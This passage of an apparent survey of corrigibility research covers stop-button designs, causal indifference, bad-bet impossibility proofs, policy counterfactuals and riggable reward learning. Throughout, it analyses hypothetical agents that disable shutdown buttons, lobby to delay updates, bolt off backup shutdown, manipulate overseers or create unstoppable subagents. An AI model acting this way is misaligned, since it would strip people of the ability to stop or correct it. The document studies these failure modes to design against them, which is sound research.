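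Equipment is different because the charge shrinks when equipment breaks. An agent with an intact goal could earn nothing from electric cars on a broken assembly line, so the compensation makes up for the loss. In another simulation, the electric assembly line would fail at the tenth step unless the agent gave up one petrol car at the third step. The uncompensated agent gave up the car, but the compensated agent did not, and after the button press it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle. This is the neglect that Soares and colleagues had predicted.

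Holtman's repair is to add a penalty to the reward function that applies before the press:

$$g_c(x) = \begin{cases}-10{,}000 & \text{if } V(R_S, x) < 5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent now loses 10,000 units if it lets its ability to earn reward after a press fall below 5, so it gives up the petrol car and protects the assembly line. The penalty doesn't depend on when anyone presses, so it creates no new reason to lobby. It also settles the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements by relaxing the fifth a little, since the agent no longer maximises the original reward alone. Several designs from 2024 onwards also give oversight a value of its own. But the penalty protects only what the designer thought to measure. It preserves the factory's ability to build electric cars, but not other products that people might later want.

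The compensation doesn't protect the button, either. Holtman gave the agent one chance to disable it. When doing so reduced that step's output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When it made no difference to output, the agent was indifferent, and when it raised output by 1%, the agent was willing to disable the button and build petrol cars for the rest of the run. Carey found the same sensitivity to small gains. Holtman proposes making tampering difficult. For example, a remote centre could keep sending cryptographically signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent would treat their absence as a button press. To disable that button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

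To test subagents, Holtman let the agent build a second petrol assembly line, run by a subagent that either obeyed a stop signal or ignored it. The two kinds cost the same. The compensated agent was indifferent between them, but with the added penalty it chose the obedient one. Reducing the compensation to 90% also led it to choose the obedient one, but gave it a weak incentive to lobby. Neither measure would help with a subagent that builds only petrol engines, because the reward function used after the button is pressed counts whole cars. Holtman expects that capable agents will usually prefer subagents they can redirect, since their own plans may change, and he relies on this to meet the fourth requirement.

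He proves that the agent pursues exactly the earlier reward function, penalty included, until the press and exactly the later one afterwards. The proof assumes that:

- the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged;
- no reward function gives different values depending on which one is installed in the agent;
- nothing else in the world responds to which one is installed.

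The first assumption rules out successful bribes and any accident that scrambles the agent's reward function. The proof does not show that the agent will leave the button alone or that all its subagents will obey, so Holtman also needs the expensive button and the expectation about subagents.

### From a button to an input terminal

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function at any time. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system at least as capable as people across most problems.) The agent receives similar compensation at each change, and Holtman proves that it always acts as though its current reward function will never change.

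This stops it from lobbying in the original car factory, but it also leads to waste. In one simulation, just before the switch to electric cars, the agent interrupted production to build machinery for making more petrol cars, and never used the machinery. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to civil servants who go on awarding grants under a failed policy until the day it ends. He also sees an advantage: a project team that must plan as though nobody will cancel the project won't spend its budget lobbying managers to continue it.

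Some lobbying returned when Holtman added a backstop, a second way for people to stop the agent if the first fails. If the factory kept building petrol cars after an update, people would attack it after three steps and disable the petrol machinery. To calculate its compensation, the agent imagines a future in which it ignores the update, and in that future people attack. The attack makes the imagined future less valuable, so the compensation no longer makes up for everything the agent loses from the update, and the agent has a reason to delay it. Armstrong's survey had described the same problem with compensation based on a failed signal. In the simulation, the agent lobbied only when one round of lobbying could move the update by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps.

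Holtman finds it "encouraging" that the incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful, but the reason is less encouraging. In the simulations where lobbying is most powerful, the imagined agent holds off the imagined attack until the end of the run or prevents it altogether, so the compensation covers the loss again. The real agent stops lobbying because it calculates its compensation from a future in which it successfully manipulates people.

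The physical terminal also needs separate protection, because the proof of indifference concerns only the digital signals that reach the agent's processor. An agent indifferent to those signals could still take the terminal apart to repair a broken sensor. To keep the agent from neglecting other equipment, Holtman extends the earlier penalty to a large set of possible reward functions, so that the factory can still make many different products. He expects this to favour subagents that the agent can easily stop or redirect, at least when resources are limited and the future is uncertain.

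*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) rebuilds the stop button and the terminal for agents that plan in a deliberately altered model of the world and then carry out the same actions in the real one. In 2020, Holtman had called the problem of proving that subagents remain under control "still largely open". One obstacle he mentioned is that an agent can win in some competitive situations by creating a subagent that nobody can stop.

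## Fixed weights on imagined instructions and the bad bets they cause, 2016–2023

Causal indifference gives an agent a reason to maintain its shutdown code without a separate penalty like the one Holtman added to his car factory. The agent scores each policy twice, once for a world in which the stop button is pressed and once for a world in which it is not, then adds the two scores using weights it cannot change. Carey and Everitt credit the method to the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor (2016). The idea came from Chris Olah, and Taylor helped formalise it in *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*.

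### Scoring both positions of the button

Let $N$ be the agent's normal utility and $S$ its shutdown utility, as before. If $q$ is the weight on the world where the button stays up, a policy $\pi$ scores

$$q\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no press})] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press})]$$

Carey and Everitt add the two expectations without weights, which ranks policies the same way as $q = 0.5$. Doubling the shutdown utility has the same effect as doubling its weight, so a value of $q$ means little until the designer puts both utilities on a common scale.

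Under utility indifference, the compensatory reward cancelled the shutdown utility out of the agent's plans. Nothing cancels it here. With equal weights, the furnace agent's choice about its shutdown code looks like this:

| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses | Compensated score | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the code | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 4.995 |
| Delete the code | 10 | −100 | 10 | −45 |

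The agent now keeps the code. It also picks the gentle plan B, which is worth 9 units whether or not anybody presses the button, over plan A, which is worth 10 if nobody presses it and −100 if somebody does. For the same reason, the agent has reason not to build subagents that ignore the stop signal, since they would keep running in the world where the button is pressed and lower the shutdown utility. The agent still gains nothing by talking people out of pressing the button, because each world counts for half whatever people do.

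This protection has a price. If deleting the code gained 150 units instead of 0.01, an agent with equal weights would delete it. In a LessWrong discussion of an early form of the rule, one participant imagined an AI that thinks it must take over the world in order to save it. It builds an army of subagents and decides that making them stoppable is not worth the extra risk of failure. The designer can scale up the shutdown utility, but it may then swamp the normal utility in everyday decisions. (Carey and Everitt prove that a large enough penalty for failing to shut down produces an obedient agent, on further assumptions about the human.)

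Carey and Everitt point out that the agent also has no more reason than before to keep people informed. The furnace's temperature display affects whether anyone presses the button, but both halves of the score take the button's position as given, so the agent will still switch off the display to save a little effort.

The agent's reasons to maintain the equipment depend on where the designer imposes the press. If the designer imposes it at the button, the agent has a reason to maintain the wire and the code, since the signal must pass through both. If the designer imposes it on the signal that reaches the processor, the agent can let the wire corrode. The agent has no reason to keep the path to the button clear in either case.

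### Ignoring most of the probability

Taylor describes using a three-sided die to get the same behaviour without imposing anything. With a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ the die shows $a$, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up. With the same probability it shows $b$, and a mechanism pulls the button down. In all other cases, the button moves only if somebody pushes it. The agent can see the button but not the die. It receives its normal utility if the die shows $a$, its shutdown utility if the die shows $b$, and nothing otherwise.

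When the button is pressed, the agent can't tell whether a person or the mechanism pressed it. If a person did, nothing the agent does will count toward its objective, so it acts as though the mechanism did and shuts down. Before the button is pressed, the agent has to serve both utility functions at once. Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows which function it will pursue.

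If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the agent gives no weight to 99.8% of the probability. Taylor thought this explained two problems with the design. In the rare worlds the agent does weigh, the button's position has nothing to do with what people want, so the agent will accept bets that make sense only if the two are unrelated. It will also prepare for people to push the button, find that it doesn't move, and try to stop the agent by other means. Taylor credits Yudkowsky with pointing out this second problem. She thought it would be better to avoid imposed events, but was unsure whether any such solution exists.

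Sometimes a suitable rare event already exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert hall and later earns reward for serving drinks to anyone who wears one. If it maximises its total reward, it gives everybody a wristband to serve more drinks. A human also checks the ID of one guest in a hundred at random. The designers can therefore reward only drinks served to checked guests, with 1 for an adult and −1 for a minor. The robot can't influence who gets checked, and it usually can't tell whether a check took place. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults.

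The robot behaves well because the guests the human checks are a fair sample of all the guests, whereas the days on which a hidden mechanism holds a button up don't fairly represent the days on which people leave it alone. Armstrong's distinction in *All the indifference designs* between choosing not to press and pressing without success applies here too. Causal indifference also includes the reverse case, in which the button goes down although nobody wanted it to. People may then try to restart the furnace, and an agent that gets its shutdown utility by staying off would have a reason to stop them.

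### A coupon worth one cent

A coupon example from a later Alignment Forum post illustrates the first of Taylor's problems. The coupon pays a dollar if nobody presses the agent's shutdown button. Somebody already has a finger on the button, so a press is 99% likely and the coupon's expected value is 1 cent.

An agent with equal weights values the coupon at $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ cents and will pay any price below that. At 40 cents, it expects to gain 10 cents on average but actually loses 39. It would also accept 51 cents for a promise to pay a dollar if somebody does press, and would lose 48 cents on average.

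These prices assume that a cent is worth the same under both utility functions. If the shutdown utility function rewards only shutting down, spending money doesn't lower the agent's utility in the world where the button is pressed, so the agent will pay almost the whole dollar.

Which bets the agent gets wrong depends on where, between the button and the agent's code, the designer imposes the imagined instruction. In an example from the early LessWrong discussion, the agent can give up 1 unit now to receive 2 units if no press occurs, although people are certain to press. Suppose the designer imposes the instruction on the signal that the agent's code reads. The agent rejects the offer if it depends on whether people physically push the button, because it still expects them to. It accepts if the offer depends on the signal, since the signal stays off in the imagined world and the deal earns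 it a net 1 unit there. Imposing the instruction closer to the processor therefore leaves fewer bets for the agent to get wrong, but leaves more of the wiring unprotected.

### Why the agent resists a backstop

The same button press gives the agent a reason to defend itself against a second means of shutdown. Suppose again that the furnace agent can expect 10 units if it runs undisturbed and 2 if people press the button, see no effect and cut the power. It can bolt the door to the power switch at a loss of 1 unit.

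In the world where the button stays up, the finger is still there, and the people almost certainly push and fail. The agent expects about 2 units there without the bolt and 9 with it. In the world where the button goes down, the bolt only lowers the agent's score by 1 unit. With equal weights on the two worlds, the bolt adds $0.5 \times 7 - 0.5 \times 1 = 3$ units to the agent's score.

In reality the button works and the people are about to press it, so the agent gets nothing in return for the unit. But the bolt leaves the people without a backstop if the button ever jams. Taylor suggests that the agent might instead manipulate people psychologically so that they don't resist after the button fails. She considers telling people not to use any other means when the button fails, but finds this "both brittle and unrealistic".

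A compensated agent can have the same incentive. In Holtman's simulations with an attack on the factory, it led the agent to lobby for a later update. The agent here is indifferent to whether or when anyone presses the button, but it still works against the people who would act if pressing it failed.

### Weights that follow the evidence

Replacing fixed weights of one half with the real probability of a press helps less than one might expect. In Olah and Taylor's original version, the weights are the real probabilities of each button state under the policy the agent follows. The agent looks for a policy that scores best under the weights that the policy itself produces, and it gets no credit for changing those weights.

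Suppose somebody has a finger on the button one day in five, and almost nobody presses it on the other days. The overall probability of a press is then about 0.2, so the weights are 0.8 for no press and 0.2 for a press. These weights are right on average but wrong on a day when somebody has a finger on the button. On such a day the agent will pay up to 80 cents for the coupon, which is a worse bet than it would make with equal weights.

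A coin example from the discussion under *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* shows the fault. An agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 units only if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 units only if it isn't. The agent should make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, which would earn 2.5 units on average. Instead it always makes paperclips and earns 1.5. By its own scoring, following the coin is worth only 1.25 units, because in the imagined world where the button is stipulated to be pressed, the coin is as likely to have landed tails as heads.

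Another commenter thought the designers had asked for this behaviour, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the agent is supposed to ignore effects that pass through the button. The first commenter replied that designers also want the agent to be able to begin a safe shutdown when it notices people getting ready to stop it, while still not trying to influence whether they press the button.

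The original weights can also give the agent a score that has little to do with what it earns. Taylor describes a game of ten steps. On each step the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press its own stop button or destroy the button. People press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The agent earns one unit for each paperclip if nobody presses the button, and otherwise one unit for each step it spends shut down.

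One commenter calculated that the agent should choose at random, making paperclips until somebody stops it with probability 5/9 and shutting down at once with probability 4/9. By the agent's own scoring, each option is worth about 5.6 units, but it actually earns about 1.1 on average. When it shuts down at once, nobody has any reason to press the button, so the ten steps of shutdown earn nothing. When it makes paperclips, people always press the button, and it earns only 2 units for the last two steps.

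The post with the coupon proposes a repair that lets the agent learn from what people are doing. The designer imposes both the button's state $b$ and the people's behaviour $f$, such as whether there is a finger on the button, and weights each combination by its probability:

$$\sum_{f,b} P(f,b \mid \pi_0)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_b \mid \mathrm{do}(f,b)]$$

Here $U_b$ is the normal utility if the button is up and the shutdown utility if it is down. The probabilities come from a fixed policy $\pi_0$ that the agent does not choose, so the agent can't shift them by its actions.

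When the agent sees a finger on the button, only the combinations with a finger matter to its next decision. Among these, the pressed state has 99 times the weight of the unpressed state. The agent therefore values the coupon at 1 cent, which is correct. The bolt is no longer worth buying, because it gains $0.01 \times 7 = 0.07$ units in the unpressed world and loses 0.99 in the pressed one. The agent would still fit the bolt if it cost less than about 0.08 units. According to the proposal, an extremely capable maximiser would find such cheap defences, but a milder optimiser would probably not bother.

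The coupon will be right only if the agent can see the finger and accurately estimates what it implies, and the designer has included the finger in $f$. If a sign that people are about to press, such as an angry telephone call, comes earlier than anything in $f$, the agent will ignore it as it ignored the coin.

An inaccurate estimate matters more for shutdown than for coupons. The furnace agent loses 0.01 units by keeping the shutdown code, which prevents 100 units of damage if somebody presses the button. With learned weights, the agent deletes the code if it puts the chance of a press below about 1 in 10,000. Suppose it wrongly puts the chance at 1 in 20,000 when the real chance is 1 in 5. Deleting the code then causes its owners about 20 units of damage on average. People want a shutdown button mainly for an AI that has gone wrong, and one way an AI can go wrong is by having a faulty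 model of the world. In the proposal, overconfidence is therefore a fatal objection to learned weights.

### A minimum weight for shutdown

The second repair lets the agent learn that a press is certain, but never that one is impossible. Its name is lower-bounded counterfactual corrigibility. One way to write the rule is to reserve a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total weight for a press:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{f,b} P(f,b \mid \pi_0)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_b \mid \mathrm{do}(f,b)] \;+\; \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press})]$$

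Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05. When the button is pressed, the agent values the coupon at 0.95 cents, slightly less than its real worth. It still leaves the power switch alone, because it gives even less weight than before to the world where the button is not pressed.

The agent now overpays for the opposite kind of coupon, which pays a dollar if somebody does press the button. Suppose nobody is near the button and the real chance of a press is 0.1%. The coupon is then worth a tenth of a cent, but the agent will pay about 5 cents for it.

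| | Equal weights | Learned weights | Minimum weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if nobody presses, with a finger on the button (worth 1 cent) | 50 cents | 1 cent | 0.95 cents |
| Pays if somebody presses, with nobody near the button (worth 0.1 cents) | 50 cents | 0.1 cents | 5.1 cents |
| Shutdown code, when the agent wrongly puts a press at 1 in 20,000 | Keeps it | Deletes it | Keeps it |

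The prices again assume that money has the same value under both utility functions and, in the first two rows, that the agent's estimates are right.

The agent never overvalues a coupon by more than 5 cents per dollar of face value, but the loss still grows with the size of the bet. It would pay about $51,000 for a million-dollar coupon worth $1,000. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would reduce the loss, but also the amount the agent is willing to spend on keeping itself stoppable. The same extra weight on a press causes both, so a designer who wants the agent to spend money on staying stoppable has to accept some losses on bets.

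The proposal also discusses an agent that picks the policy with the best worst-case score over several sets of weights. This doesn't remove the bad bets, because the agent would still give up a lot on one objective for a slight improvement on whichever objective was doing a little worse.

### A courier and two kings

The 2023 post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* explains why better weights could not have removed every bad bet. Let $X$ be an event to which the agent should be indifferent, such as its own shutdown, and let $U$ be the utility function that it should otherwise pursue. The proof concerns two conditions:

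- Sane pure bets: if two actions make $X$ equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher real expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected utility than another when $X$ happens, and also when $X$ does not happen, the agent prefers it.

An agent that breaks the second condition is willing to do worse in both cases to change which one arises. With a shutdown button, that would mean accepting lower utility to cause or prevent a press.

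In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting. He is an eloquent pacifist who tries to persuade the local king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Real expected utility | Score with equal weights |
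|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two conditions now lead the agent round in a circle:

1. If the courier goes to Northland, betting on Southland is worth 0.8 and betting on Northland 0.1. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers to bet on Southland.
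2. Sending that same bet to Southland instead avoids the fee, which gains 0.1 whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers to send it there.
3. With the courier in Southland, a bet on Northland is worth 0.8 and a bet on Southland 0.1. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers to bet on Northland.
4. Sending the bet on Northland to Northland avoids the fee again. By weak indifference, the agent prefers this, and it is back where it started.

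No consistent ranking of the four actions satisfies both conditions. An ordinary maximiser satisfies the first but breaks the second, because it pays the courier's fee to tilt the war in favour of its bet. An agent with causal indifference and equal weights satisfies the second by saving the fee, but it breaks the first by betting on the side that will probably lose, and earns 0.1 when it could have earned 0.8.

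A similar problem exists for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes. The proof connects weak indifference to the second and third requirements of Soares and colleagues, which forbid incentives to prevent or cause a button press. It connects sane pure bets to the fifth, which requires the agent to maximise its normal utility. An agent can therefore accept a bad bet even when the bet can't influence the button. Suppose an agent can place a sealed bet on its own shutdown that nobody will open for 364 days. It gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The agent of Soares and colleagues accepts this bet, and so would an agent with causal indifference if its shutdown utility didn't count paperclips.

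Several commenters questioned whether the conditions are worth having. One imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence either by running careful studies with people's cooperation or by releasing a virus that works faster and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the shutdown button is extremely unlikely to be pressed either way, sane pure bets requires the AI to release the virus. The commenter concluded that designers should give up this condition and suggested adding the scores under an imposed press and an imposed absence of one, which is causal indifference. But the virus still scores better in the world where nobody presses the button, so the agent would reject it only if its shutdown utility counted releasing the virus as a failure.

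A second commenter suggested tossing a coin between the two actions worth 0.8, which gives each country an even chance of winning. This is sensible in the example, but it doesn't answer the proof, because the agent's preferences among the four original actions are still circular.

Another commenter proposed an agent that cares only about what happens while an "on switch" is on. This removes the circularity, because one side of the bet no longer matters to the agent. The reply was that such an agent would stake a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the shutdown button. The commenter accepted that the agent would bet at terrible odds, but did not want an AI to plan to do well after its shutdown.

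Thornley (2024) proved three more theorems of this kind in *The shutdown problem*. They suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

### When a bad bet does little harm

These results do not rule out an agent that breaks one of the conditions in a limited way, so that its losses stay within known bounds. The minimum weight is meant to produce such an agent, and $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the agent can overestimate a press.

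How much an agent loses in practice depends on what its shutdown utility rewards. The hope behind the proposal for a minimum weight is that shutdown will be easy to complete, so that the agent can reach the highest possible shutdown utility with the resources it already has. More money or equipment would then not improve the shutdown, and the agent would have no reason to pay 5 cents for the second coupon. If the furnace needs only a few lines of code and a working valve for shutdown, the agent keeps both and continues its work.

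Other instructions require more resources. An agent that may be ordered to make tables can always use more wood, so a minimum weight on that order would lead it to stockpile wood it will probably never need. The proposal recommends learned weights for such orders. An overconfident agent would then be short of wood when the order came, which is a much smaller failure than being unable to stop. The minimum weight is for instructions that the agent must be able to carry out even if its model of the world is wrong.

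An agent that always gives some weight to the shutdown button being pressed may use a lot of resources to protect its ability to shut down, even when a press is very unlikely. This can happen in a volatile environment, where many things could destroy the button or the people who use it.

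## Rewards set by what a default policy would have led to, 2015–2020

A designer can also fix a default policy and base the agent's reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this the policy counterfactual. The agent can't change what the default policy would have led to, so it gains nothing by manipulating the real event, but people also can't use the real event to steer the agent.

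### Wristbands for everyone

Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the method with their robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the guests are adults and half are minors. The robot sees whether a guest looks adult, and this impression is right two-thirds of the time. It can give the guest a wristband, withhold one, or ask for ID, which shows whether the guest is an adult. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human checks the guest's ID and corrects any mistake.

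The robot has two jobs, with a reward for each:

- At the door, it loses 1 unit if it asks for ID, because this bothers the guest, and 1 unit if a human has to correct its decision.
- At the bar, it gains 1 unit if it serves a guest who has a wristband and loses 1 if it serves a guest who has none.

Either reward works well by itself. With the door reward alone, the robot gives wristbands to the guests who look adult. It never asks for ID, because asking lowers its reward by a full unit, while guessing lowers it by only 1/300 of a unit on average. With the bar reward alone, the robot serves only the guests with wristbands.

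When the designers add the two rewards together, the robot gives everybody a wristband. If it judged guests honestly, half of them would end up with wristbands, so its expected reward would be $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{300} = \tfrac{149}{300}$, or about half a unit per guest. If it gives everybody a wristband, a human catches the mistake with only one guest in 200, so the robot's expected reward is $\tfrac{199}{200} - \tfrac{1}{200} = \tfrac{99}{100}$ per guest.

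### The wristband a guest would have had

To fix this, the designers choose a default policy of always checking ID. The bar reward now depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had followed the default policy, rather than on whether the guest actually has one.

Let $X$ be the event that the guest has a wristband, $\pi_0$ the default policy, and $s$ the state of the world before the robot acts, which includes the guest's age. After a history $h$, the counterfactual event $Y$ has probability

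$$P(Y \mid h) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0)$$

The robot first uses everything it has seen to infer the initial state. It then works out what would have happened from there if it had followed the default policy, which is a counterfactual in the strict sense. Under the default policy, every adult and no minor gets a wristband, so $P(Y \mid h)$ is the probability that the guest is an adult.

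Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that $Y$ is unriggable. The second factor in the sum doesn't involve the robot's own policy. The first can change as the robot learns more, but the robot can't plan to push it in a particular direction. Suppose the robot asks an adult-looking guest for ID. Its estimate of the chance that the guest is an adult will rise from 2/3 to 1 with probability 2/3 and fall to 0 with probability 1/3, so the average estimate is still 2/3.

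Serving an adult-looking guest is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$ of a unit, and serving a guest who looks like a minor $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. The real wristband does not affect these values. If the robot gives one to a guest who looks like a minor, it earns nothing extra at the bar and doubles its expected penalty at the door, from 1/300 to 2/300. It therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

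Under the default policy, the robot at the bar asks every guest for ID and then serves drinks at random, which loses an average of 1 unit per guest. This poor performance does no harm because the robot never has to follow the policy. A designer can therefore choose a default that is far too slow or expensive to use, as long as the agent can work out what it would have led to.

The repaired robot still serves minors, though fewer of them. Out of 600 typical guests, it serves 300, of whom 99 are minors, while the faulty robot serves 597, of whom 297 are minors. Asking for ID would prevent these mistakes, but in this model it lowers the robot's reward by one unit, and knowing the guest's age would gain the repaired robot only a third of a unit. If asking lowered the reward by less than a third of a unit, the repaired robot would check everybody. The faulty robot wouldn't ask even if there were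 no penalty for asking.

### A manager takes a wristband back

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the policy counterfactual is not useful if people want to use the event $X$ to actually control the agent. Adding a manager to their example shows why. Suppose the manager sees that an adult-looking guest has had too much to drink, and takes away the wristband so that the robot will stop serving them. The manager's decision is unrelated to the guest's age.

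Before the manager stepped in, the robot put the probability that this guest is an adult at 200/299. This is slightly more than 2/3, because a human check might have exposed a minor and did not. The manager's action gives the robot no new information about age, so serving another drink is worth

$$\frac{200}{299} - \frac{99}{299} = \frac{101}{299} \approx 0.34$$

and the robot serves it. If the reward depended on the real wristband, serving would be worth −1 and the robot would refuse. The manager can influence the robot only by giving it evidence about the guest's age. To make it stop, the removal would have to be about twice as likely for a minor as for an adult.

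Armstrong and O'Rourke also apply their other methods to the robot. With effective disbelief, it acts as if a human checks every guest, so it sees no point in giving wristbands to minors who would lose them again. With a corrective reward between the two jobs, any extra drinks it could sell by handing out more wristbands no longer count in its favour at the door. With causal indifference, the bar reward counts only guests whose ID a human has checked. All these versions cure the original fault, but they differ once the manager is added:

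| What the bar reward depends on | Who gets a wristband | Does the robot serve the guest after the manager steps in? |
|---|---|---|
| The real wristband | Everybody | No |
| Policy counterfactual | Guests who look adult | Yes |
| Causal indifference, using human ID checks | Guests who look adult | Yes |
| Effective disbelief in unchecked guests | Guests who look adult | No |
| The real wristband, with a corrective reward after the door | Guests who look adult | No |

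Causal indifference fails here only because of the chance event the designers chose. The method needs events that always agree with the real wristband. Human ID checks meet this requirement in the original model, but not when a manager can take a wristband from an adult. The designers could fix this by using a different event, such as a device that very occasionally adds or removes a wristband at random. The policy counterfactual can't be fixed this way, because it is meant to ignore anything that happens to the real wristband.

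The same defect is much more serious in a stop button. Suppose the furnace agent's reward depends on whether people would have pressed the button if the agent had left the furnace cold. Nobody has a reason to stop a cold furnace, so the agent keeps receiving its normal utility even when people press the button, and it has no reason to stop. A default of running the furnace gently would be a little better, because the agent would obey presses that would also have happened under that default. But it would still ignore any press made because it was running the furnace hard.

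### A child who chooses which parent to ask

The same idea can help an agent that has to learn its reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. Such an agent can gain by manipulating people's feedback.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function pays 10 units and the doctor's pays 1. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

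- If the parents always agree, the child learns the same thing from either of them. The process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the child can't change.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of each career is one half. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.
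- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child simply picks a career by picking a parent.

Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if one can write the probability of a reward function $R$ after a history $h$ as

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ runs over the possible environments. Each environment must settle the probability of $R$ by itself, whatever the agent does. The case of independent parents fails this test. Take the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker's reward function, so this environment must give it probability 1. A child who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor's, so the same environment must give the banker's probability 0.

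An unriggable process can still have bad results. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins instead. Either way, the probability that it is rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

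A riggable process can lead an agent to do worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 unit. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then gives 9 units instead of 10, while asking the father gives only 1. Yet asking the mother is 1 unit worse than asking the father by both the banker's and the doctor's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove a partial converse. For any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions, without changing the structure of the process, so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A riggable structure therefore can't rule out the sacrifice, though not every agent with a riggable process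 will make it.

Another of their theorems shows that any unriggable process can be redescribed as an uninfluenceable one that produces the same behaviour, if enough possible environments are allowed. However, the redescription may be odd. For the independent parents, it assigns to the world where both say "banker" a reward function of one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which is hard to see as something the child has learned about careers.

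A procedure that sounds careful may be easier to manipulate than a crude one. The post *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the paper, imagines an AI that meets two guards, one truthful and one a liar, and wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If the AI asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, it learns a real fact about the world, though often the wrong one. If it must be sure which guard is truthful before it asks, it can manipulate the process. An AI that finds death easier to provide, and expects the truthful guard to say "cake", can put off becoming sure forever. It could also use the delay to force the guard to say "death".

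### A message that nobody wrote

Armstrong and colleagues repair such processes with a default policy, an idea Armstrong had posted in 2017. They compare three instructions to a newly built agent. If the designers tell it to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward itself. The third instruction is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if the designers had not turned the agent on. The agent can still write a reward, but it learns nothing from what it wrote about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

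In general, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$ and let each environment determine the reward function that the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, because the agent's real actions don't appear in the formula.

They tested the repair in a small grid where an agent can collect money, worth 10 units to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move costs 0.1. The father stands closer to the agent than the mother does. An ordinary learner gives each career equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual learner has a default policy of walking to the mother, so its reward function is the one she would name. They trained each kind of agent 1,000 times in each of four situations and treated the mother's answer as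 correct.

| What the agent knows | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
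| The parents agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first situation, the ordinary learner wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer can set its reward function. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and ends up with the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

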